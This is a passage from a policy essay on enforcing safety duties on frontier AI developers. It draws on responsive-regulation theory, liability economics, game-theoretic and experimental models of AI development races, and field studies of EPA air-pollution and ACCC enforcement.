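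A developer's own stake in avoiding disaster is a weaker reason to run the test if skipping it brings in new business as well as saving money. If reaching the market early is worth $1 billion and skipping the test carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of disaster, only a developer worth more than $10 trillion would have enough at stake to wait. A high value can even encourage haste, because the developer can lose it to a competitor as well as to a disaster. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion would lose half its value by falling behind, and running the test makes that one percentage point more likely. The test then costs it an expected $5 billion, while skipping the test costs an expected $1 billion even if the risk of disaster is one in a thousand.

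The threat's deterrent effect also depends on the developer's estimate of the risk. If managers at a firm worth $1 trillion put the risk at one in 100,000 when it is really one in 10,000, they see an expected loss of only $10 million and skip the $50 million test. A check beforehand protects the public from this honest mistake, but the prospect of punishment does not. In the worst cases, there may also be no company left to sue and no court to hear the case. Executives who expect to die in a catastrophe already have a strong reason to avoid it, and the law does not add to that incentive.

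Insurance solves only part of the problem. Shavell noted that if someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium pays for damage that the buyer would never have had to pay for. Firms therefore tend to buy too little. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considered laws that require firms to hold a minimum of assets or insurance before engaging in a dangerous activity. Such laws can improve firms' decisions, but they can also exclude firms that have few assets and ought to be allowed to operate.

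Whether compulsory insurance makes a firm more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. In the earlier article, Shavell contrasted a safety device, whose presence an insurer can easily confirm, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, whose quality it may be unable to judge. If the insurer can't tell good training from bad, it can't lower the premium for good training, and the utility has less reason to provide it. An AI insurer could probably confirm that a developer had run a test, but might struggle to tell whether the developer had tried hard to find problems. An insurer also can't pay out more than it owns, so for a large enough disaster it is judgment-proof as well.

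Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less than due care. Taking due care then removes the firm's liability rather than just making it less likely, so a firm may take due care even if its assets fall somewhat short of the harm it could cause. A regulator can go further and penalise a firm for a missing precaution before anyone is harmed.

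### The exception for catastrophe

Some of the pyramid's supporters accept that it does not suit hazards of this kind. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky's *Smart Regulation* (1998) makes an exception for them in a chapter that Gunningham wrote with Darren Sinclair. *Designing Smart Regulation*, an abridged version of that chapter, applies the exception to situations with "a serious risk of irreversible loss or catastrophic damage", where "a graduated response is inappropriate because the risks are too high". Gunningham and Sinclair explain that "the endangered species may have become extinct, or the nuclear plant may have exploded" while the regulator is still working out how far up the pyramid to go.

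This earlier wording does not require the loss to be imminent, unlike their version in Drahos's edited volume *Regulatory Theory* (2017), so a harm that is years away could qualify. The break-even rule supports the earlier wording because it considers only how likely and how large the loss is, not when it would happen.

Gunningham and Sinclair suggest replacing escalation with what they call a horizontal approach, in which the regulator applies several instruments at once instead of holding the tougher ones back. For an AI developer, this might mean a required safety test, an outside audit and compulsory insurance, all from the beginning. But they also warn against using every available instrument, because firms can cope with only so many requirements and some instruments work against each other. Regulators who declared every AI risk catastrophic would quickly end up using too many instruments.

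Baldwin and Black (2008) make a similar criticism more cautiously in *Really Responsive Regulation*. They write that when a risk is potentially catastrophic, climbing the pyramid step by step may not be feasible, and the right reaction may be "immediate resort to the higher levels". They add that a risk assessment can justify moving up the pyramid early even when the danger is less than catastrophic, at least if the assessment is cheap. Assessing frontier developers might be fairly cheap in total because there are so few of them.

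Going straight to the higher levels helps only if the regulator learns of the breach before the harm occurs. Even a regulator that prosecutes the first offence has trusted the firm until then. If the first offence can be the disaster, faster escalation cannot replace checking the firm beforehand.

In a footnote, Baldwin and Black mention a defence of persuasion from Kristina Murphy's work on the Australian Tax Office. It holds that regulators should try persuasion first where they can, because firms that think the regulator treats them fairly are more willing to comply. This is a good reason to be polite and to explain why a check is necessary. But it is a weak argument for doing without the check, because it comes from taxation, where the authorities can usually collect an unpaid bill later.

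Baldwin and Black also report an objection by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, that responsive regulation bases the penalty on the firm's cooperation and pays too little attention to the seriousness of the breach. It can therefore punish an uncooperative firm more heavily for a trivial breach than a cooperative firm for widespread harm. Yeung is concerned that this is unfair, but it is also dangerous where harm is irrecoverable. A developer that is friendly, apologetic and quick to promise improvements could receive a light penalty for a lapse that could have killed a great many people.

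### Moving the pyramid upstream

A defender of the pyramid can accept all of this and still apply it to upstream duties, because a breach of those duties can be corrected even if the hazard they guard against may be irrecoverable. Suppose a developer must send the regulator the results of a safety test two months before it releases a model, and it misses the deadline. The regulator notices the same day and has two months to escalate through the pyramid before the release.

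In the break-even rule, q is the chance that a disaster happens before the regulator corrects this breach. If the model is dangerous only after release, and the developer won't release it during the dispute, q might be one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even loss is then $1,000 trillion, so starting with persuasion is the cheaper policy for almost any harm that can be given a dollar value.

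Upstream duties also avoid the judgment-proof problem, because the expected penalty only has to exceed what the developer gains from the breach. If skipping the test saves $50 million and the regulator would notice half the time, a fine slightly above $100 million is enough. A developer worth $100 billion can pay that, but it could not pay for a disaster costing $1 trillion. The threat of a fine is also more credible, because the regulator can impose it several times without bankrupting the company.

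Gunningham and Sinclair's advice on "buffer zones" fits this reply well, although they wrote it for voluntary schemes covering a whole industry. A government that lets an industry regulate itself needs a trigger that brings in tougher rules if the scheme fails. They argue that the trigger should go off well before the harm becomes unacceptable, and that the gap should be wider where failure matters more. Their example is Australia's scheme for phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. If the industry missed its targets, compulsory quotas would take effect automatically while Australia was still well within its international commitments. They also recommend several triggers, such as random inspections, independent auditors and whistleblowers, in case one fails.

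For an AI developer, the buffer is the time between the missed duty and the dangerous act, and the regulator has to protect that time. The regulator can be lenient about the penalty for a missing test, accepting an apology and helping the developer run the test properly, but it can't let the release go ahead until the test is done. Lawmakers can ensure this by requiring approval before release, as they do for some other dangerous products.

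Ayres and Braithwaite's chapter on the pyramid, *The Benign Big Gun*, includes Australia's drug and motor-vehicle safety regulators among the agencies behind that phrase. These regulators could keep a product off the market after its maker had spent a fortune developing it. When a maker needs permission to sell, the regulator can be patient, because the product stays off the market while the two sides talk. The restraint of these agencies is therefore poor evidence that regulators should try persuasion first when a firm can act without permission.

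### When the upstream reply fails

The reply fails if the first breach the regulator can see is the harm itself. A duty to protect a model's weights from theft is one example. Weak security is an upstream breach, and the developer can correct it in time if someone finds it. But if nobody tests the security, the regulator may learn that it was weak only after the weights are stolen, when no measure in the pyramid can recover them.

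Reporting deadlines can come too late in the same way. A duty to report two months before release does not protect against a model that causes harm inside the company while staff are still training it or using it for their own work.

Duties to report are especially vulnerable, because the regulator often relies on the firm to reveal its own breach. Baldwin and Black give the example of British sea fishing, where inspectors could examine only a very small proportion of vessels and landings. The quota system therefore relied heavily on fishermen to report their own catches. Many under-reported, and nobody could tell how many breaches went undetected. A regulator in that position knows neither e nor q, and learns little from punctual reports. It can regain the buffer by carrying out its own tests or inspections, but then it incurs K after all, if only for the duties that it can't observe in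 any other way.

The reply also fails if the duty does not cover the actual hazard. A developer might run every required test and file every report on time, while the danger comes from an ability that the tests don't measure. Compliant developers are then dangerous too, and they far outnumber evaders. With e at 0.05 and q at one in a thousand, evasion adds a risk of 5 in 100,000 per developer per round. If each compliant developer still carries a risk of one in ten thousand, compliant developers add 9.5 in 100,000, almost twice as much, so the regulator could stop every evasion and most of the risk would remain.

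Ayres and Braithwaite similarly warn of inspectors who concentrate on simple, visible violations and neglect the deeper problems behind them. They see this as a result of relying too much on punishment, but a regulator that relies on persuasion can make the same mistake if it spends its time on friendly discussions of late paperwork.

Regulators find it hard to avoid this mistake with rare disasters because they have so few to learn from. Under risk-based regulation, a regulator directs its inspections at the firms that score highest for risk. Gunningham (2015), in *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, doubts that this is useful when the regulator can measure only routine failures and not rare events with severe consequences, and he gives the financial crisis of 2008–09 as an example. He also expects it to work better for injuries at work than for occupational diseases, which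 are hard to identify and may take years to appear. An AI regulator that ranked developers by how often they filed late would have the same problem. It would learn which companies were badly organised, but that might have little bearing on which was about to release something dangerous.

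## Simulated AI races and laboratory games

Scholz's model has one firm and one regulator. A frontier AI developer also has rivals, and one benefit of skipping a safety test is a lead over them. Researchers have built several formal models of this race. In most of them, developers respond to one another, but the regulator is either missing or reduced to a fixed chance that a developer is caught. The models are therefore weak evidence about the enforcement pyramid itself, but more useful for understanding how competition changes a developer's reasons to comply.

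### A race with a prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams racing to dominate a field of AI. A team that always plays safe needs W rounds to finish. In each round, a team plays either safe, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is more than 1. The teams share a market benefit b in every round in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish wins a much larger prize, B, and teams that tie split it.

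A team that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and a team that plays unsafe half the time runs half that risk. In each round, others also have a fixed chance of discovering the unsafe work, and if they do, the team earns nothing for that round. This penalty is the model's only form of regulation.

Some teams always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others play safe in the first round and then copy the rival's last move, a tit-for-tat strategy aimed at a competitor. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who meet in pairs, tend to imitate whoever is doing better, and occasionally switch strategies at random. They worked out which strategies the population would use most of the time.

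In their main example b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and the prize is 10,000. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, so the market benefit of 4 hardly matters. Two safe teams share the prize. Two unsafe teams also share it, but they get there 1.5 times as fast and keep it only if they avoid disaster. Both are better off playing safe if

p > 1 − 1/s,

which here means a disaster risk above 33 percent. But imitation favours safe play only if

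p > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 78 percent. The 3 appears because an unsafe team does so well against a safe one. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet either kind. A safe team wins half the prize from another safe team and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins half from its own kind and the whole prize from a safe team, which is three times as much in total, before allowing for its speed and the disaster risk. When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, the teams would all gain if everyone played safe, and they end up playing unsafe.

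Copying the rival doesn't help in a short race. A team that starts safe falls half a step behind in the first round, then matches the rival's speed and never catches up. The threshold for the copying strategy is therefore the same 78 percent as for always playing safe.

Getting caught makes no difference to the threshold either, because the team loses only one round's market benefit. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher rule, under which the team loses that benefit in every later round, but the results in the short race stayed the same. This is a serious problem for the middle of the enforcement pyramid. If a developer believes it is close to a decisive lead, penalties that reduce its current income may not affect its decision, even if the regulator keeps imposing them.

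A sanction that takes away the prize would work better. Han and colleagues did not model one, but their model can be extended to include it. Let d be the chance that a regulator bars an unsafe winner from the market before it collects the prize. The winner then keeps the prize with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and safe play spreads if this is below 1/(3s), or 0.22. That requires d to be above 44 percent if the winner's disaster risk is 60 percent, and above 78 percent if the winner faces no such risk. The top sanction can therefore make safe play spread when the lower rungs can't, but only if developers think the regulator will probably use it.

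With more competitors, the disaster risk must be higher before imitation favours safety, because a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the others. With N teams, the 3 in the second formula becomes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). For five teams this is about 11.4, and the disaster risk has to exceed 94 percent.

### When the race is long

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and the teams earn mainly from the market benefit. With no chance of getting caught, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If one team is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe team earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. These payoffs exclude losses from any disaster.

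Always playing safe now holds out against always playing unsafe only if the disaster risk is above 64 percent, but copying does so above just 25 percent. A copying team loses out to an unsafe rival only in the first of a million rounds and then earns as much as the rival, while a team that always plays safe loses out in every round. The same logic applies in Scholz's model, where cooperating is worthwhile if enough rounds remain in which cooperation could be lost.

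A good chance of detection reverses the ranking. If an unsafe team has a 50 percent chance of being caught each round, always playing safe can compete with unsafe play even when there is no risk of disaster, while copying the rival needs a disaster risk of about 17 percent. This is because a safe team gets the whole market whenever its unsafe rival is caught, but a team that copied the rival's unsafe move may be caught too.

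This shows how a rival's tit-for-tat differs from a regulator's. A rival that responds to a skipped test by skipping its own adds to the danger, while a regulator that responds with a fine does not. Copying can keep developers safe as long as none of them skips a test, but once one does, it leads others to skip tests too, which it was supposed to prevent.

Han and colleagues conclude that in a long race with a fairly low disaster risk, policymakers should encourage unsafe play. With no detection, for example, the players would earn more if they all played unsafe whenever the risk is below 50 percent, but copying keeps them playing safe down to 25 percent. However, "social welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. An extension adds harm to the other teams in the race, but not to anyone outside it. The conclusion may be reasonable for a failed product that ruins its maker, but it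 doesn't apply to a model that helps somebody start an epidemic.

It's hard to say which kind of race frontier developers are in. They have large revenues now, as in the long race, but some of their managers may think that whoever gets ahead in the next few years will stay ahead. Managers act on what they believe about the race, and Han and colleagues suggest that talk about how close the finish is could change how the race goes.

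### Promises with penalties

In this model, punishing every unsafe move can also stop risky work that would have benefited the teams. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled penalties only for teams that break a promise to play safe. Before the race, each of two teams can offer to play safe throughout. If both agree, the commitment holds, and either the rival or an outside institution slows down a team that then plays unsafe. A team that never promised can play unsafe without penalty.

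In the main version, the penalty cuts an unsafe team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of an honest team. A milder version cuts it by 0.5, which only removes the unsafe team's advantage. When a rival imposes the penalty, the rival slows down too.

In a short race, this arrangement produced the best outcome for the teams at almost every level of risk. At low risk, teams mostly declined to promise and played unsafe. At intermediate risk, the most common strategy was to promise, keep the promise and punish cheats. At high risk, teams played safe without promising. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some teams that promised and cheated survived. An outside institution produced similar results, though the milder penalty improved safety less at intermediate risk.

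The penalty works because it affects speed, which decides a short race. A regulator might approximate this penalty by suspending a training run or delaying a release, both of which are incapacitating sanctions. The model gives no support to fining a company for breaking a voluntary commitment, unless the fine is large enough to slow its work.

Teams can also avoid punishment by refusing to commit. In the model this does little harm, because committed teams play unsafe against those that refuse, so refusing brings no advantage over them. Threatening to play unsafe is an alarming way to hold an agreement together if the danger is to the public. A law that sets the same duties for every developer would not need that threat. The institution in the model also punishes automatically. It never warns, raises penalties in steps or forgives, so the results can't show whether those parts of the pyramid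 help.

### Slowing down without a regulator

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a more recent model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* to examine whether competitors might restrain themselves. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities. In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance and can pause or speed up at any time, while safety research improves at a steady pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

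If this risk is low enough, the firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research, and the leading firm pauses when it gets too far ahead. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster and when the firms are more patient.

Suppose that profits grow by 20 percent a year when both firms race, that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and that the risk of disaster jumps to a fixed level as soon as the firms get ahead of safety research. Keeping pace with safety research would cost the firms 10 percentage points of growth. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing together is then worth more to them than racing together only if the risk of disaster is at least about 10 percent a year. A 1 percent annual risk of a disaster that ends the company, and perhaps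 causes much wider harm, would not be enough to make pacing the more profitable choice.

The figure is so high because the firms count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about society's losses. A regulator could also encourage restraint by threatening to revoke a racing firm's licence, since the firm would weigh that risk much as it weighs the risk of a disaster.

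Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress until they deploy it. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain restraint. A regulator that sees only released models faces the same problem, because a developer can use the delay to gain a lead that a later penalty may not remove.

### Models in which somebody checks

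The evolutionary models describe a population in which unsuccessful players imitate successful ones. A regulator doesn't imitate the firms it oversees, and it has duties and powers that they lack. Imitation also requires many players and many failures to learn from. There are only a few frontier developers, and if one of them causes a catastrophe, the others may not get to learn from it. The models' exact thresholds therefore mean little for real companies. The comparison between a one-off prize and a stream of income still applies, because it affects any developer that weighs its gains.

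*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to enforcement. Its model gives users and developers different roles. A developer makes either safe or unsafe AI. Some users always adopt it and some never do. Others play tit-for-tat. They adopt at first, accept a lower payoff to check whether the AI was safe, and refuse to adopt again if it was unsafe. Another group checks every time until it has seen enough safe rounds, then checks only occasionally.

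Suppose a developer earns 4 each round a user adopts its product, safety costs it 1 a round, and there are ten rounds. With a tit-for-tat user, safe AI earns 3 a round. Unsafe AI sells only once, so it averages 0.4 a round even without a penalty. With users who always adopt, unsafe AI earns 4 a round, so safe AI is more profitable only if the penalty for unsafe AI is more than 1 a round.

When every developer is safe, users who check on them spend effort and find nothing, so users who never check do better and become more common. Unsafe AI then becomes profitable again. Bashir and colleagues found that safe and widely used AI lasts only if penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and the burden of checking is low enough for users to do it at least occasionally. Similarly, an inspectorate that has gone years without finding a serious breach can look unnecessary when someone proposes cutting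 its budget.

Still, these users are not much like a regulator climbing the pyramid, because they can reject a product but can't set the penalty, which is fixed by the rules of the game. Developers also stay safe or unsafe throughout, so the model can't be used to test whether forgiveness brings firms back into compliance.

Some recent models do include regulators as players. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), a regulator can either enforce the rules or be lenient, and users may consider its reputation before trusting an AI product. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate either the developers or the regulators. The regulators in that model benefit when people adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales, so they have reason both to look after the industry and to reassure its customers. But a choice between enforcing and being lenient gives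 a regulator only two levels of response, without the intermediate steps of a fuller enforcement pyramid.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates a market in which bad coverage damages a developer's reputation. Publicity alone led developers to make safe products in some conditions, but not when the coverage was too unreliable, or when following the news or making AI safe cost too much. So where the lower rungs of the pyramid rely on embarrassment, someone outside the company needs accurate information.

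Regulators can also do harm by asking for too little. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a game between a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it. In some cases, a weak safety requirement leads to a less safe product than no requirement would. This finding concerns where to set the standard, which the regulator decides before choosing how to respond to violations.

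*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), which simulates firms that learn to exploit regulation, has the most adaptive regulator. In one version, the regulator tightens its threshold and audits more often when it observes more harm or when firms start to cluster just inside the limit. In another, it learns by trial and error whether to tighten the rules, relax them or change the number of audits. A further version adds random variation to the audits and a safeguard that depends on a noisy and partly delayed measure of harm. Watching for clustering near the limit could work for upstream duties, because the regulator can respond before anyone is harmed. Waiting for observed harm to rise would be too late if that harm is irrecoverable.

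### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a short version of the race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant ran a company that competed with one other, and both chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The payoffs per round were those of the long race described above, from 0.6 to 2.4, and unsafe development again moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last.

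The company in front at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, or 50 if it tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

In the riskier groups, two participants stood to earn much more if both played safe than if both played unsafe. In an average race, two who always played safe would earn 59 each. Two who always played unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent.

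The game also shows why a response has to come in time. When the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival starts safe and then copies the participant, playing unsafe once in the first round loses the participant about 6 units on average, because the rival draws level in the next round and only the risk of a setback remains. The same move in the fifth round gains about 2 units, because one time in five the race ends before the rival can respond and the participant takes the whole prize. So even uncertainty about when the race will end doesn't protect cooperation when a single unsafe move can decide the outcome.

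*Humans Are More Diverse*, a reanalysis of the data by Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), found that participants played unsafe in an average of 56 percent of choices over the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would play safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found practically no difference, although both groups played somewhat safer than a 10 percent group that the researchers added later. People's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict who played unsafe.

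This result counts against the exact thresholds in the evolutionary models. With its standard settings, the model of this game predicts that unsafe play falls from 98 percent to about 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer match by assuming that players respond only weakly to differences in payoff and often try something else at random. That may well be true of people in an online experiment, but it also means that the model fits their behavior best when incentives have little effect on its predictions.

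Players seemed to respond more to the rival's last move than to the risk. In one of the main regressions, the odds of an unsafe move were more than twice as high after the rival had made one in the previous round. The researchers connect this with earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which most players use something like tit-for-tat, according to a 2018 paper by Dal Bó and Fréchette. But they looked for a link with the rival's last move only after their main predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to unsafe play than others, the link was much weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

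The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. Participants who were ahead tended to play safer when both players had just played safe, but the statistical significance of this result depended on whether the analysis included their first move. The result fits Scholz's expectation that struggling firms are the most likely to cheat, but adds little support for it.

Participants in this experiment decided alone within two minutes and could lose only what the task paid. A company's managers answer to shareholders, lawyers and employees, and have far more at stake. They might be more careful than the participants, or more willing to take risks when a competitor is about to overtake them, but an experiment of this size can't show which. The participants also saw exactly what their rival had done in the previous round, how far it had got and how much risk it had built up.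 Developers know much less about one another, so copying a rival's safety practices would be harder and more prone to error.

Replacing people with language models doesn't solve this. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same game, and their average rates of unsafe play ranged from 17 to 83 percent. They also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A model can therefore give plausible answers in every round without understanding its position. Even a model that played perfectly would show what the payoffs reward, not how a company decides.

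The experiment also leaves out the two parties that matter most to the pyramid, the regulator and the public. Nobody warned participants who played unsafe or offered to overlook a first lapse. A setback took away only the winner's earnings, so participants who accepted a high risk were risking only their own money. A developer that releases a dangerous model also endangers people who have no share in the prize.

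## Field studies of escalating enforcement

Regulators have used escalating enforcement for decades, so there is evidence from real regulators and firms. But Nielsen and Parker (2009) observed in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. One difficulty is deciding what counts as success. Black and Baldwin (2007), who studied enforcement at Britain's environment department, point out that regulators' objectives are not always clear and that several agencies often share enforcement. They consider it "extremely hard" in many cases to say whether regulation has succeeded.

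The most detailed measurement concerns air pollution in the United States, where public databases record inspections and fines at more than 100,000 plants.

### How repeat polluters draw more scrutiny

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts enforce the Clean Air Act. They classify a plant with an unresolved violation as a "regular violator" and can classify one with serious or repeated violations as a "high priority violator". High priority status brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing the problem.

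*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) describes a large oil refinery in Texas that had committed only minor violations until 2011. That year, someone there closed a valve that should have stayed open, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other organic compounds. The leak made the refinery a high priority violator. When it had another small release the next year, much like the earlier ones, the regulator doubled the fine. The extra scrutiny continued through several more releases until the refinery had invested twice in pollution control and monitoring, and it returned to ordinary treatment in 2013.

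The EPA's system differs from tit-for-tat in two ways. A high priority violator must resolve every outstanding violation, including minor ones, to leave that status, so one round of good behaviour is not enough. A plant can also go straight to the top group for one grave breach, such as failing to obtain a required permit. The EPA's criteria include substantial failures in testing, monitoring or reporting, which are breaches of upstream duties.

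Blundell and colleagues calculated these averages for 2007 to 2013:

| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection in a quarter | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine per quarter, counting plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance that the plant invests in pollution control in a quarter | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

The averages alone don't prove that escalation works. High-priority violators may pay more because they break the rules more often or more seriously, and they may invest more because they have more to fix.

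### Working out what scrutiny costs a plant

To separate these explanations, Blundell and colleagues modelled a violator's choice each quarter between investing in pollution control and waiting. Investing costs money now but makes a return to compliance more likely, while waiting means putting up with the inspections and fines. Among high priority violators that had invested in the previous quarter, 49 percent returned to compliance, 26 percent became regular violators and 25 percent remained high priority violators.

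The researchers couldn't observe what investment or scrutiny cost each plant, so they inferred these costs from what plants did. If plants invest when this saves them a certain amount in expected fines, but not when it saves less, investing must cost about that amount. Regulators in different regions and industries combine inspections and fines differently, which helped the researchers estimate the cost of each. They also allowed costs to differ across several types of plant.

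For the most common type, 44 percent of plants, an investment is as burdensome as a $450,000 fine, and an inspection is as burdensome as a $37,400 fine. A quarter as a high priority violator is as burdensome as a $5,600 fine, on top of the inspections and fines that come with it. Using the averages in the table, the total burden of that status is about $28,000 a quarter, more than half of it from inspections. But the second most common type, 17 percent of plants, seems to benefit from being inspected.

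Whether a cost of $28,000 a quarter is enough to make a plant invest depends on how much the plant values future costs and savings. Blundell and colleagues assumed a discount parameter of 0.95 a year, which includes a roughly 1 percent chance that the plant will close. At that rate, remaining a high priority violator indefinitely costs about $2.2 million, so investing $450,000 is clearly worthwhile. At the 0.8 that Scholz used, remaining one costs about $525,000, and investing is only just worthwhile. At 0.48, the earlier figure for a developer that sees a 0.6 chance of another round, remaining one costs about $170,000, and the plant does better to tolerate the scrutiny.

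These calculations are rough, because an investment may fail and its cost varies from quarter to quarter. But they show how much the result depends on plant operators being patient and on their plants being almost certain to still be operating next year. The researchers assumed that patience rather than measuring it.

### Removing the escalation

Blundell and colleagues then simulated how the same plants would respond to other systems of fines. To remove escalation, they set equal fines for regular and high priority violators in the same industry, region and category of potential harm, and assumed that the high priority label itself put no burden on a plant. They left the extra inspections in place because they couldn't predict how changing them would affect the violations regulators found.

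| Policy | Average fine per plant per quarter | Average pollution damage per plant per quarter | Plants that are high priority violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Equal fines, same total collected | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Equal fines, same pollution damage | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
| Double fines for high priority violators | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |
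| Violators pay for the extra damage they cause | $55,240 | $1.32 million | 1.7% |

If regulators collected the same total in fines without escalating them, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To keep damage at its existing level without escalation, they would have to collect 519 percent more in fines. Escalation lets them reserve large fines for the few plants that don't respond to small ones. This matters because bankruptcy law, legal caps and political pressure limit the fines the EPA can impose.

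The size of the effect is uncertain. The $4.04 million estimate has a standard error of $1.19 million and depends on differences among plants. When Blundell and colleagues gave every plant the same costs in a version of the model reported in a 2019 revision of the paper, removing escalation raised pollution damage by only about 21 percent.

Differences between plants matter because escalation sorts them by compliance cost. Plants that can fix a problem cheaply do so while fines are low, and the others hold out until fines rise. The EPA gains a lot from this sorting because it can't set each plant's penalties to match its compliance costs. An AI regulator with a handful of developers could study each one directly, so it would probably gain less. It would still benefit from keeping most fines low.

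The last row of the table is the most worrying for severe harms. If violators had to pay for the extra damage they caused, pollution damage would fall by about 14 percent and the share of plants that are regular violators would fall from 3.5 to 1.6 percent, although average fines would be 173 times higher. Under the existing system, regulators deliberately go easy on a first violation so that a plant has more to lose by committing another. That makes sense when the first violation is a small leak, but a first violation that could cause irrecoverable harm is the one regulators most need to deter.

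### Powerful agencies that rarely punish

Doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce pollution damage by only about 3 percent. This seems to count only weakly against Braithwaite's prediction that harsher sanctions at the top of the pyramid make persuasion more effective at the bottom, because a fine averaging about $16,000 a quarter is trivial compared with losing a licence. Braithwaite's own evidence came from Australian agencies that could do far more damage to a business.

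Braithwaite and his colleagues used statistical methods to group 96 agencies by how they enforced the law. One group, the "benign big guns", included the Reserve Bank, which could take over banks and seize gold, and oil and gas regulators that could stop production on a rig at enormous cost. These agencies held such powers in reserve and hardly ever prosecuted anyone. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal was also in the group, and a lawyer for a consumers' association described its approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

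The survey did not measure how effective the agencies were, so their restraint has several possible explanations. Firms may have complied because they feared the agency, the agency may have been too close to the industry to punish it, or its powers may have been too drastic to use. The last explanation may fit the Broadcasting Tribunal, because Braithwaite himself considers the power to close a station too drastic to be credible on its own.

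He later put more weight on how a regulator comes to use its power. In a passage from 2002 that Parker (2021) quotes in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, he advises regulators to turn to punishment "only reluctantly and only when dialogue fails". He argues that people are more likely to accept coercion as legitimate if the regulator has tried talking first. This limits what a big gun can achieve by itself. An AI regulator that has to block a dangerous release at once can't first show that dialogue has failed, so it would have to earn legitimacy by discussing the rule with developers before anyone broke it.

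### Whether firms think enforcement is fair

Nielsen and Parker tested responsive regulation on the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. They distinguished the tit-for-tat version of the theory from one that draws on restorative justice, which aims to get wrongdoers to repair the harm they caused and to reform. A company could satisfy a tit-for-tat regulator by complying only because it calculates that evasion isn't worthwhile, but restorative justice is supposed to change its attitude as well.

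In a related study, Parker and Nielsen examined how businesses' views of the ACCC related to their attitudes and to how they managed compliance, meaning the internal systems they used to obey the law. Businesses that saw the ACCC as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair also had better attitudes. Parker and Nielsen take this as support for responsive regulation, but only a minority of businesses saw the ACCC as a responsive regulator.

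This support is modest, partly because it depends on businesses' perceptions. A company that already takes the law seriously may be more likely to think its regulator fair, so compliance could lead to a good opinion of the regulator as well as result from it. Better internal systems also don't guarantee fewer breaches. An AI developer could have a safety team, a training programme and a detailed manual, and still release a model it should have held back.

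Business leaders also objected to how the ACCC enforced the law. In *What Do Australian Businesses Really Think of the ACCC*, Parker and Nielsen write that criticism from big business peaked in 2002 and 2003, at the end of Allan Fels's time as chairman. Parker uses the term "compliance trap" for the problem that arises when firms see tough enforcement as illegitimate. If the regulator stays tough, it may lose the goodwill on which persuasion depends, and the firms may lobby to weaken the law. If it backs down, it suggests that the breach was not serious.

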